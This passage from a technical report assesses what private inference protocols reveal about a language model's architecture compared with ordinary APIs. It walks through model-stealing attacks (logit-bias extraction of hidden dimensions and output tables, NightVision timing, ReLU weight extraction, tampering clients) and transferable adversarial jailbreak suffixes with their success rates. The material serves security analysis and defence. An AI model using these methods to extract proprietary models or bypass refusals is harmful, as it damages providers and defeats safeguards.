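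The client of a private protocol receives answers, just as an API client does, so whatever it can infer from the answers alone is not an added leak. This comparison is fair only if both services return the same kind of answer. If the API returns only text and the private protocol returns a score for every token in the vocabulary, anything the client can calculate from those scores counts as an added leak.

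### Why the scores give away the hidden dimension

A language model's last step multiplies a vector h, whose length is the hidden dimension d, by the output table W. The result is a list of scores, called logits, with one score for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose d is 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens, whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Scores |
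|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 10) |

A client who sees only the scores can check that the list for C is twice the list for B minus the list for A. The list for every further prompt would also be a combination of the lists for A and B, so the client can conclude that the hidden vectors have two entries.

In general, the client writes the lists from n prompts as the columns of a matrix Q, which equals WH, where H is the matrix of the n hidden vectors. Every column of Q is a combination of the d columns of W, so the rank of Q (the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a combination of the others) is at most d. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, note that the rank is exactly d if W and H both have rank d, which is nearly always true of large models once n exceeds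 d. For Llama 3 8B, the client would need slightly more than 4,096 lists. The lists can be incomplete, because any selection of more than 4,096 tokens is normally enough.

APIs that reveal scores usually return log-probabilities, which are the logits minus a constant shared by every token in the list. The client can remove that constant by subtracting the first token's value from every value in the list. In the example, this leaves (0, 1, 2, −1), (0, −2, 1, 2) and (0, −5, 0, 5), and the third list is still twice the second minus the first.

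Real models round their numbers, so the lists are never exact combinations of one another. The client instead calculates the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for a sharp drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047. GPT-2 Small has a hidden dimension of 768, but they found the drop at 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 of those dimensions.

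A language model produces one list of scores for each token it generates, and a client with enough complete lists can work out the model's hidden dimension. Encrypting the computation doesn't prevent this, because the client needs only the outputs. If a private service returned complete lists for a model like Llama 3 8B, about 4,100 tokens of output would be enough.

### The attack of 2024 and the restrictions that followed

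No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned a complete list of token scores. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the scores of tokens they chose. A customer could take the most likely token as a reference and add a large bias to four others, which pushed them into the top five. After correcting for the bias, the customer knew how those four scores compared with the reference token's and could repeat the process with the next four tokens.

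With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models. They found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, for $1 and $2. For another $4 and $12, they recovered both models' output tables, up to an unknown d × d matrix G. They can't determine G from the scores, because replacing the table W with WG and each hidden vector h with G⁻¹h would leave the scores unchanged. They also found the exact hidden dimension of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800, but did not try to extract the tables.

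OpenAI confirmed all five sizes and asked the researchers not to publish the one for gpt-3.5-turbo. They agreed and deleted the attack data. But *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) had independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of about 4,096 for that model.

Before publishing, Carlini and colleagues told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the paper suggests is to reject queries that both use a logit bias and ask for log-probabilities, because the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. A logit bias alone is still enough, because the client can work out the scores by adjusting the biases until a different token ranks first. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score.

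Accounts of today's restrictions differ. Ellis, Wang and colleagues write in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) that most commercial providers now return only the log-probability of the token the model produced, and no longer accept a logit bias. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta write in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) that a client can still use OpenAI's logit bias to find the log-probability of any token. If an API allows this, a client can find the hidden dimension cheaply, so it hardly counts as an additional leak when a private inference protocol reveals it.

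The known attacks on scores reveal information only about the last layer. The 2025 paper by Finlayson and colleagues shows how a client could learn somewhat more about that layer. Normalization places the hidden vectors on a sphere, and the output table stretches the sphere into an ellipse in d dimensions. Fitting the ellipse would reveal how the table stretches and rotates the vectors. But the work grows with the sixth power of d. Finlayson and colleagues fitted the ellipse for a model with d = 64, and by the same formula d = 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as much work.

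### NightVision: one log-probability at a time

In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues presented NightVision, an attack that works under the stricter rules. Each query returns one sampled token and its log-probability. The client can't choose which token's score it sees, so it keeps sampling until the same tokens have come up after many different prompts.

1. The client looks for prompts that almost any token could follow. Strings of five random characters from scripts such as Arabic, Braille and emoji work well. It also sets the temperature, which evens out the probabilities, to 2, the maximum on most APIs.
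2. It samples the next token up to a million times for each of 20,000 prompts and records the log-probabilities.
3. It arranges them in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token. The table has gaps where a token never came up. The client repeatedly deletes the row or column with the largest share of gaps until none are left.
4. It estimates the rank of the remaining table. The values fall off smoothly here, without the sharp drop of the 2024 attack, so the client looks for the point where the curve bends most and rounds up to a multiple of 128.

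The final table needs at least d tokens that came up after every remaining prompt, which is why the attack takes so many samples.

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, and by 9% on average for mixture-of-experts models. The estimate was exact for 4 models and within 10% for 12. For the hardest dense models, it was off by 49% to 64%. Even the maximum budget was too small for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same dimensions as Llama 3 8B. The method searched for the bend between 1,655 and 3,077, so it could not have found the true dimension of 4,096.

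The layer count comes from timing. The client sends long prompts, asks for a single token and measures the wait. For a prompt of ℓ tokens and a model with L layers, Ellis and colleagues approximate the time as

T ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α.

The constants α and β come from open models with known dimensions. The client measures T for prompts of different lengths, calculates L · d from the slope, and divides by its estimate of d to get L. To estimate the parameter count, it assumes a Llama-style network and, unless it has better information, uses the proportions of Llama 3 8B. These give about 13d² parameters per layer, plus the input and output embedding matrices.

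Errors in d partly cancel in this calculation. If the client underestimates d by 25%, it overestimates the layer count by a third, and its estimate of the parameter count for the layers, 13 · L · d², is only 25% too low.

For models above 3 billion parameters, the layer and parameter counts had average errors of up to about 53% when the client already knew the correct hidden dimension. The whole attack, run on models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, had average errors of about 40% for the hidden dimension, 25% for the layer count and 65% for the parameter count. Below 3 billion parameters, the timing estimates were often off by more than 100%.

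Timing a commercial service would probably be harder. Ellis and colleagues ran the models themselves, one request at a time, on a single GPU. A public API may queue requests, process them in batches or spread a model over many GPUs. The formula also assumes that the computation in every layer grows with the square of the prompt length. The Qwen 3.5 models, which use a form of attention that needs less computation in some layers, required a separate fit.

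### What the estimates cost

NightVision takes more than 2 × 10¹¹ tokens for a model with billions of parameters, and about 8 × 10¹¹ at the maximum setting. That would cost $200,000 to $800,000 at $1 per million tokens, or $1 million to $4 million at $5. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, but only about one token in 40 is output, so the total would rise by only about 10% if output cost five times as much.

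The number of queries may be a bigger obstacle than the price. The smaller budget corresponds to about 5 billion samples, which would take 58 days at 1,000 per second. A provider could also notice a customer who sends billions of strings of random characters. The server in a private protocol can't read the prompts, so it would have to detect such a customer by counting them.

Ellis and colleagues calculate that NightVision uses 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the most restricted version of the 2024 attack. The real gap is probably larger, because they assume that the older attack collects a score for every token in the vocabulary, when slightly more than d tokens would be enough. For Llama 3 8B, collecting only that many scores would reduce the older attack's token use by a factor of about 31.

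An interactive private protocol gives the client the exact hidden dimension, layer count, number of heads and feed-forward width from a single query. Suppose NightVision uses the API to estimate a hidden dimension of 4,096, and the client treats its average error of 23% as a limit. Fifteen multiples of 128 lie in that range, so learning the exact value from the protocol adds log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits. An estimate of 32 layers with an error of up to 53% leaves 33 possibilities, so the exact layer count adds about 5 bits. These gains are small, but the client would have to spend heavily on the API to get even the estimates.

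Nearly all of NightVision's cost comes from estimating the hidden dimension d. The timing part takes only 10 million tokens, or $10 at $1 per million. This weakens protocols that hide the layer count but reveal d, as SECO would if its gateway server ran the first layer of a transformer. The client could take d from the protocol, time the same model's ordinary API and estimate the number of layers at about that cost.

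### Estimating the parameter count from what a model knows

Two other methods use only the text of the answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. A model has to store such facts, like the year a small museum opened, because it can't work them out by reasoning. Earlier studies estimated that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model that stores more facts needs more parameters.

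The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Li gave it to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line to their scores. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores. When Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others, half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of 3. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in both directions. For mixtures of experts, scores followed the total number of parameters more closely than the number active for each token.

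On this line, a difference of one percentage point changes the estimated size by about 16%, and ten points change it by a factor of more than four. A model that declines to answer can therefore look much smaller than it is. Li estimates 1.6 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 but 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not a smaller model. The largest estimates are extrapolations, since very few open models have a trillion parameters or more.

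The estimates also depend on the scoring rules. The first version of the paper deducted points for wrong answers. Two researchers who reran its code found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. Small models guess wrong especially often, so this raised their scores, flattened the fitted line and inflated the estimates for large models. After correcting this and removing about 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, they estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, compared with the paper's 9.7 trillion. They found the basic idea sound but the estimates for closed models unreliable.

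Li acknowledges this check in the revised version, which no longer deducts points and leaves out 89 ambiguous questions. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Scoring choices alone can change an estimate severalfold, so the results are best read as orders of magnitude.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates only a lower bound on a model's size. Each prompt contains a fragment of 4 to 24 tokens from one of 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and the model must supply the next word. Nearly all training sets contain these texts, so differences in accuracy should mostly reflect how much a model can memorize. Testing a model takes 123,000 prompts but only a few million tokens, which cost a few dollars at $1 per million.

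Nikolić combines the accuracies into a single number and fits a curve that predicts model size from it, using 19 open models that are not mixtures of experts. When each model was left out of the fit in turn, its predicted size was within a factor of two of its true size, so half of the predicted size serves as one lower bound. The other is the size of the largest of those 19 models that the tested model clearly outperforms. The method reports the higher of the two. On 16 open mixtures of experts, the reported bound was between 11% and 86% of the true size.

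The bounds for closed models include 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion each for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. Nikolić reads the identical OpenAI figures as a sign that the company has stopped making its models larger. The evidence for this is weak, because 111 billion is the size of Command A, one of the 19 reference models, and an open model with a trillion parameters received the same bound.

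Both methods would work just as well through a private protocol, because they need only the model's answers. An ordinary API therefore already reveals a model's rough size, and the added leak is a more precise figure. With Li's margin of error, a model the size of Llama 3 8B could have anywhere from 2.5 to 26 billion parameters, while the client of an interactive protocol could narrow this to between 7.27 and 8.84 billion.

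### Which facts a private protocol adds

The table compares an API under the stricter rules, which returns one log-probability per token, with an interactive protocol in which the server alone computes all matrix products. "Not found" means none of the attacks above recovers the fact.

| Fact | Ordinary API | Interactive private protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | Estimable, with an average error of 23% in tests; exact and cheap if the API accepts a logit bias | Exact |
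| Layer count | Estimable from timing, with an average error of up to about 53% above 3 billion parameters | Exact |
| Total parameters | Estimable, often only to within a factor of three | Within about 10% for a model like Llama 3 8B |
| Number of heads and feed-forward width | Not found | Exact |
| Activation function | Not found | Visible, apart from constants the server can keep secret |
| Number and width of experts | Not found | Exact in protocols such as SecMoE |
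| Sets of keys and values | Not found | Hidden |
| Output table | Recoverable up to an unknown matrix if the API accepts a logit bias | Hidden by the protocol, but recoverable in the same way if the answers include complete scores |
| Weights of the other layers | Hidden | Hidden |
| Learning rate and mix of training data | Hidden | Hidden |

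## What the architecture of a frontier model is worth to others

Suppose a laboratory served its best model through an interactive private protocol, and a competitor signed up as a client. From one query, the competitor would learn most of the model's dimensions and its activation function. This would cost the laboratory a lot only if four things were true:

1. Its architecture differs from the ones other developers have published.
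2. The difference saves computation or makes the model better.
3. The competitor could use the architecture without the laboratory's data and training recipe.
4. The competitor would not soon have found something equally good anyway.

Outsiders can't settle any of these for a closed model, but there is public evidence on all four.

### What developers have already published

A competitor can copy many large architectures without any leak. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists the sizes and attention designs of 94 open-weight models that use only part of their parameters for each token. The table shows five of them, from the Chinese developers Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek and Xiaomi (MiMo).

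| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Latent attention |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Two forms of compressed attention |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each layer of latent attention |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables | 8 billion reading the prompt, 16 billion writing | Compressed attention and a sliding window |
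| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL | September 2026 | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | Six sliding-window layers for each global layer |

All these attention designs are meant to reduce the memory and time needed for long texts. Standard attention needs a lot of both because it stores a key and a value for every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them. Latent and compressed attention store a smaller version of the keys and values. A sliding-window layer uses only the most recent tokens. Kimi Delta Attention replaces the growing store with a running summary of fixed size.

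Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* lists 70 layers and 384 routed experts for MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL, and 48 layers and 256 experts for the smaller model in the same family, with links to the configurations. In the earlier MiMo-V2.5, each key has 192 numbers and each value has 128. A client of the interactive protocol would learn less about a closed model than is already public about MiMo.

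The same table shows that architectures are still changing. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash came out less than five months after V4-Pro and, unlike V4-Pro, splits the network into an encoder and a decoder. If open developers change their designs this quickly, a closed laboratory could well have a design that nobody has published.

The open models that closed laboratories release show little sign of this. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Google's Gemma 4 26B both combine sliding-window and global attention layers, and both have several heads share keys and values, as Llama 3 8B does. But a laboratory would probably leave its best ideas out of a model it gives away, so these releases are weak evidence about its main products.

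### How much a better architecture saves

Researchers usually express the value of a new method as a compute multiplier. If a method has a multiplier of m, a developer who uses it needs only C/m training operations to match a model that took C operations to train without it.

Estimates of the overall yearly reduction in compute needed for a given capability are high and very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts it at about sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates for pretraining whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It gives a best guess of tenfold with later training stages included, and an 80% interval from 2 to 50. These figures include all sources of improvement, such as better data, and the article gives a reason to doubt that architecture could explain so much. DeepSeek-V3 came almost six years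 after GPT-2, so tenfold progress a year would make it about a million times more efficient, yet the two networks don't look very different.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much different improvements contributed to algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same accuracy. They also trained transformers and LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, at several sizes and extrapolated the gap between them to 2023 training budgets.

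| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6× | 12% |

Architecture was by far the largest source of progress, but nearly all of it came from one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Most of the smaller changes since then gave gains of less than 1.5×, though Gundlach and colleagues take a figure of about 2× for mixtures of experts from other studies. A leak today would more likely reveal a smaller change like these, unless a laboratory is keeping a successor to the transformer secret.

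The 352× figure relies on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and according to Epoch AI, the largest compute budgets in the comparison are about five orders of magnitude beyond those in the experiments.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) later compared architecture with data directly. For each year covered from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took one public model recipe and one public text dataset, then trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data gave a gain of 12.0× over the oldest, or 1.51× a year, and the newest model recipe gave 3.7×, or 1.24× a year. A model recipe also includes the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule, so the architecture's own share at this scale is below 1.24× a year.

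Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models matters little. Much of that work keeps very large training runs stable and within memory, which an experiment with small models can't measure. Their benchmark scores also don't reflect changes that only make a model cheaper to run. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, likewise attributes most of the progress to data, but observes that large laboratories have begun to adopt bigger architectural changes, such as DeepSeek's latent attention, than they did between 2022 and 2024.

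Developers have also improved their models a great deal without changing the architecture. Kimi K2, K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code appeared over eleven months with the same total size, active size and type of attention. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Most of that improvement presumably came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which a protocol's transcript does not reveal.

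Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train because of rapid algorithmic progress. This is evidence that Anthropic has valuable secrets, but algorithmic progress includes data and training methods as well as architecture.

OpenAI's figures are the strongest hint of an unpublished advance in pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to the company's results on a fixed set of its own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A new architecture could have caused the acceleration, but so could better data or much larger training runs.

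### Using a design without the rest of the recipe

Patel and Han's results suggest that a competitor could benefit from a leaked design while using its own data. They estimated one effect for each model recipe and one for each data collection, and the sum of the two explained 88% of the variation in scores. The remaining 12% includes noise and any interaction between recipe and data. They ran most combinations only once, with small models, so the result may not hold for a frontier model.

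The competitor would also need good training settings, which never enter a private inference protocol. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD, an older optimizer than Adam, at batch sizes above 128. They also cite later work in which the right settings nearly closed the gap between the two optimizers. A competitor who trained a copy of an unfamiliar design with the wrong learning rate could easily conclude that the design was bad.

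The gains from different improvements also overlap. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, all the improvements together gave a 7.9× gain, whereas multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7×. A competitor that already uses other improvements should therefore expect a smaller gain from a leaked design than the laboratory measured for that design alone.

The value of a leaked architecture also depends on the competitor's compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew from 7.9× to 29× between two accuracy levels in their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms don't help a developer until it has enough compute to use them, and cites evidence that past progress has mostly favoured large training runs. If so, a leaked frontier design would be worth most to another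 frontier laboratory and little to a university or a small company.

Even a frontier laboratory would learn only part of a new design from the transcript. In the hybrid protocol from the earlier reconstruction, the server computes all linear steps alone. A client could see that three quarters of the layers had no softmax, but it would have to guess what the server computed instead.

### How soon a competitor would get there anyway

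Competitors adopt published designs within months. DeepSeek introduced a form of sparse attention in an experimental model in September 2025. This method uses a small, fast scoring step to pick the earlier tokens that matter and ignores the others. The Chinese company Z.ai used it in GLM-5 in February 2026, and Raschka's list now includes eleven models that use it from seven developers other than DeepSeek, including Mistral and Tencent. Moonshot published Kimi Delta Attention in October 2025, and six models from other developers have used it since July 2026.

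These cases show how fast competitors can build on a known design, but not how long a secret one would stay secret, because DeepSeek and Moonshot had published theirs in full. OpenAI's o1 is a better comparison for that. OpenAI released it in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model to reason at length, and four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a full description. But OpenAI had withheld a training method rather than an architecture, and o1's release had already shown competitors that the idea worked.

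Some designs may be much harder to find independently. Gundlach and colleagues note that an improvement that helps only at large scale can look modest, or even harmful, in small experiments. A competitor might then discard it before spending enough to see its benefit. A client who saw the same design in a successful frontier model would know that a well-funded laboratory had tested it at full size and kept it. This may be the most valuable information in an architecture leak, because it would save the competitor expensive experiments.

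Against this, competitors improve quickly by other routes. If a competitor's overall efficiency grows sixfold a year, an extra 10% is worth 19 days of its normal progress:

365 · ln 1.1 / ln 6 ≈ 19

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, which would shorten the 19 days to between 8 and 13. A commenter on LessWrong objected that this result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models that used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter expects that excluding them would bring the estimate back close to earlier ones.

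### Putting a price on the leak

Let B be the competitor's training budget, and let m be the leaked design's multiplier relative to the best design the competitor already has. The competitor can now reach the same quality for B/m, so it saves

B − B/m = (1 − 1/m) · B.

With m = 1.1 and a budget of $1 billion, this comes to about $91 million. If the competitor spends its budget evenly over T months and would have found an equally good design on its own after t months, the leak saves it only t/T of that amount. The last column of the table assumes t = 6 and T = 12.

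| m | Roughly comparable to | Saving on $1 billion | Saving after independent discovery at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | A minor adjustment of widths (assumed) | $20 million | $10 million |
| 1.1 | Five months of progress in model recipes, at Patel and Han's rate | $91 million | $45 million |
| 1.24 | A year of such progress | $194 million | $97 million |
| 2 | The step from a dense model to a mixture of experts | $500 million | $250 million |

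Overlap between improvements would lower these figures further. If a competitor lost as much to overlap as Gundlach and colleagues measured, a design worth a factor of 1.1 by itself would be worth about 1.07 combined with others. The saving on $1 billion would fall from $91 million to $62 million, before any discount for independent discovery.

A budget of $1 billion would probably have to cover more than one training run. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) assumed that an Nvidia H200 costs $3 an hour. At that price and 40% of the processor's peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $210 million, and m = 1.1 would save $19 million of that. The rest of the billion would pay for experiments, failed runs and other models, where the design might help less.

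A competitor could save more on running the model than on training it. Llama 3 8B's attention heads share keys and values, so it stores 65,536 numbers for each token of a conversation instead of the 262,144 it would store if each head had its own set. This barely improves training efficiency, but it lets the same hardware serve many more conversations at once. A design that reduced a competitor's serving costs by the same factor of 1.1 would save another $91 million for every $1 billion spent on serving, every year until the competitor found an equivalent.

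### A list of dimensions is worth less than a new design

All these sums depend on the leak revealing a better design. If the laboratory uses a standard transformer, the competitor gets only a list of dimensions, and it can find good dimensions itself by training a series of small models.

The exact dimensions matter little within a sensible range. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) compared a network of 48 layers and hidden dimension 1,600 with one of 6 layers and hidden dimension 4,288, and found losses within 3%. By the paper's scaling law, making up a 3% difference in loss takes nearly twice the compute, so an extreme shape can be inefficient. But developers already know to avoid such shapes, and a competitor would gain far less from copying a shape slightly better than its own.

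The dimensions could be more useful as business intelligence. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

C = 6 · N · D,

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Suppose a laboratory has announced that a model took less than 10²⁶ operations, and a client works out from the protocol that the model has 50 billion active parameters. The laboratory can't have trained it on more than about 330 trillion tokens. The client could also estimate what each answer costs the laboratory to produce, and from the price, its profit margin.

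Outsiders already make rougher estimates of model size. Erdil used OpenAI's prices and response speed to estimate that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, perhaps off by a factor of two. The knowledge probes and NightVision can also estimate size, so the protocol's leak would mostly replace an approximate number with an exact one.

A new design could be worth the larger sums in the table, but the facts that are easiest to read from the transcript, such as widths and counts, are mostly worth the least to a competitor.

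### What the architecture adds to an attack on the weights

An attacker may want the architecture to help get the weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) recovers the weights of small ReLU networks from their outputs, but its method assumes the attacker knows the architecture.

The attack uses the sharp bend in ReLU. Suppose a network has a single hidden neuron and computes

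f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

At the point (1, 2), the neuron's input is zero. On one side of that point the output is flat, and on the other it changes by 6 for each unit of x₁ and by −3 for each unit of x₂. The attacker can conclude that the neuron's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. It can't separate the weights from the factor of 3, but it doesn't need to, since any split gives the same function. In a real network, the attacker searches for points where the output bends like this, assigns each to a neuron, and removes one layer after another. From the architecture, the attacker knows how many neurons to look for in each layer and when to stop.

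With about 3 million queries, the attack recovered a network of 100,000 parameters almost perfectly. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez et al., 2024) extended the approach to an image classifier with about 1.2 million parameters. Llama 3 8B is about 6,700 times larger than that, and Kimi K3 more than 2 million times. The method also doesn't fit softmax, normalization or SiLU, which is a smooth function without bends.

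Hiding the architecture would do little to protect the small networks on which these attacks work. Rolnick and Kording proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) that an attacker can often work out both the architecture and the weights of such a network from its outputs alone.

A private protocol could still make extraction easier than an ordinary API does. The attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov needs inputs that the attacker can adjust by tiny amounts. A language model's API accepts only whole tokens, but the client in Themis looks up the token vectors itself and could encrypt any vector instead. The server could not detect this, because the input is encrypted. However, the attack also needs very precise outputs, and the approximate arithmetic of CKKS adds errors to every output.

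The more serious threat comes from clients who break the protocol. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra et al., 2021) attacked several protocols that assume semi-honest clients. By altering its messages, a client could recover the weights of image networks with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only the answers. The client has to know which layer it is tampering with, and these protocols reveal this. Padding the architecture might slow such an attack, but the direct remedy is a protocol that stays secure when the client misbehaves.

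The attack that Carlini and colleagues used in 2024 to recover OpenAI's output tables didn't require knowledge of the architecture, and it also recovered the hidden dimension. No published method recovers all the weights of a frontier-sized language model from its answers, whether or not the attacker knows the architecture.

### Adversarial examples and the model underneath

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail, such as an image with invisible changes or a prompt with a suffix that gets around the model's refusals. The most direct way to find one is to calculate how each change to the input affects the output, which requires the weights. An attacker who has only the architecture can train a substitute with the same design and hope that examples that work on the substitute also work on the original model.

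The substitute's architecture doesn't have to match the target's closely. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) trained substitutes for image classifiers without knowing their architecture, and found that the number, type and size of the substitute's layers made relatively little difference. For language models, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open models to construct the suffixes in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. With several suffixes to choose from, they succeeded with more than 80% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of those to Claude 2. They suggest that the attack worked well on GPT-3.5 partly because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Similar training data may therefore help an attacker more than a similar architecture. The attacks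 worked on large commercial models even though the attackers didn't know the models' layer counts or widths.

Knowing the architecture is much more useful if it identifies the public model that a private one was built from. Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model and keep the result secret. A client who recognized the dimensions and vocabulary of Llama 3 8B could download Llama's weights, use them to construct adversarial examples and try those on the private version.

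The same could happen with much larger models. Ember-1, from the American company Fireworks, has the same architecture and total and active parameter counts as Kimi K3. Fireworks has published this, but if a company kept the origin of such a model secret, a client could recognize K3 from the leaked dimensions. A leak of the architecture may therefore expose a company that adapts open models to more attacks than it would a laboratory that trains from scratch, even though the open model's architecture is already public.

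### Why laboratories keep these facts secret

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and architecture, the training compute, the data and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. OpenAI gave these reasons for the whole list, so they don't show how much it thought the architecture alone was worth.

More recent statements mostly concern facts other than architecture, such as training compute and perplexity. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that publishing training compute figures has a competitive downside. It adds that laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gives competitors "a clearer picture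 of where we stand". Both companies published anyway because they considered the information important for regulation or shared safety measures.

Anthropic was stricter about evidence on how AI speeds up its research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, discloses that the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That description would cover a new architecture but hardly the layer count of a standard transformer.

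The safety argument for secrecy is that efficient designs let more people build dangerous models. This argument has become more pressing as training has become more efficient. backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that Claude's low training compute is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a developer with a good enough design could stay below the limit. With m = 1.1 in the valuation formula, a developer could match a run of 10²⁶ operations using about 9.1 × 10²⁵, which would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶. Regulators could offset a leak of that size by lowering the threshold by a tenth. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that they lower it to 10²⁵, which would offset a multiplier of ten.

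## Padding a network to hide its size

A server can hide the exact size of its network by adding parts that don't affect the answer. *Oblivious Neural Network Computing via Homomorphic Encryption* (Orlandi, Piva and Barni, 2007) describes one of the earliest protocols for private inference, which places a small network in a larger grid and fills the empty positions with dummy neurons.

*Enhancing Privacy in Remote Data Classification* (Piva, Orlandi and colleagues, 2008) describes an improved version that pads the network to a grid of L layers with M neurons each. Each dummy neuron takes inputs from earlier neurons through random weights, but no real neuron uses its output. The client helps compute every neuron in the grid, so it learns that the network has at most LM hidden neurons, but not the true number or how the neurons connect.

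One of the test networks classified sonar echoes with 12 hidden neurons. A query used 153 kilobytes of traffic with a grid five times that size and 579 kilobytes with a grid 25 times that size, an increase of about 1.8 kilobytes per additional dummy neuron. The running time also grew linearly. The client's work grew faster than the server's because the client had to decrypt and encrypt a number for every neuron.

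The dummy neurons need random weights because the client decrypts each neuron's weighted sum, applies the activation function and returns the result encrypted. The server shuffles the neurons before each query and flips the signs of some sums, but the client still sees the magnitudes. If a dummy neuron had only zero weights, its sum would always be zero and the client could identify it as a dummy. The same would happen in BAYHENN and SAFHIRE, whose clients also decrypt unmasked results.

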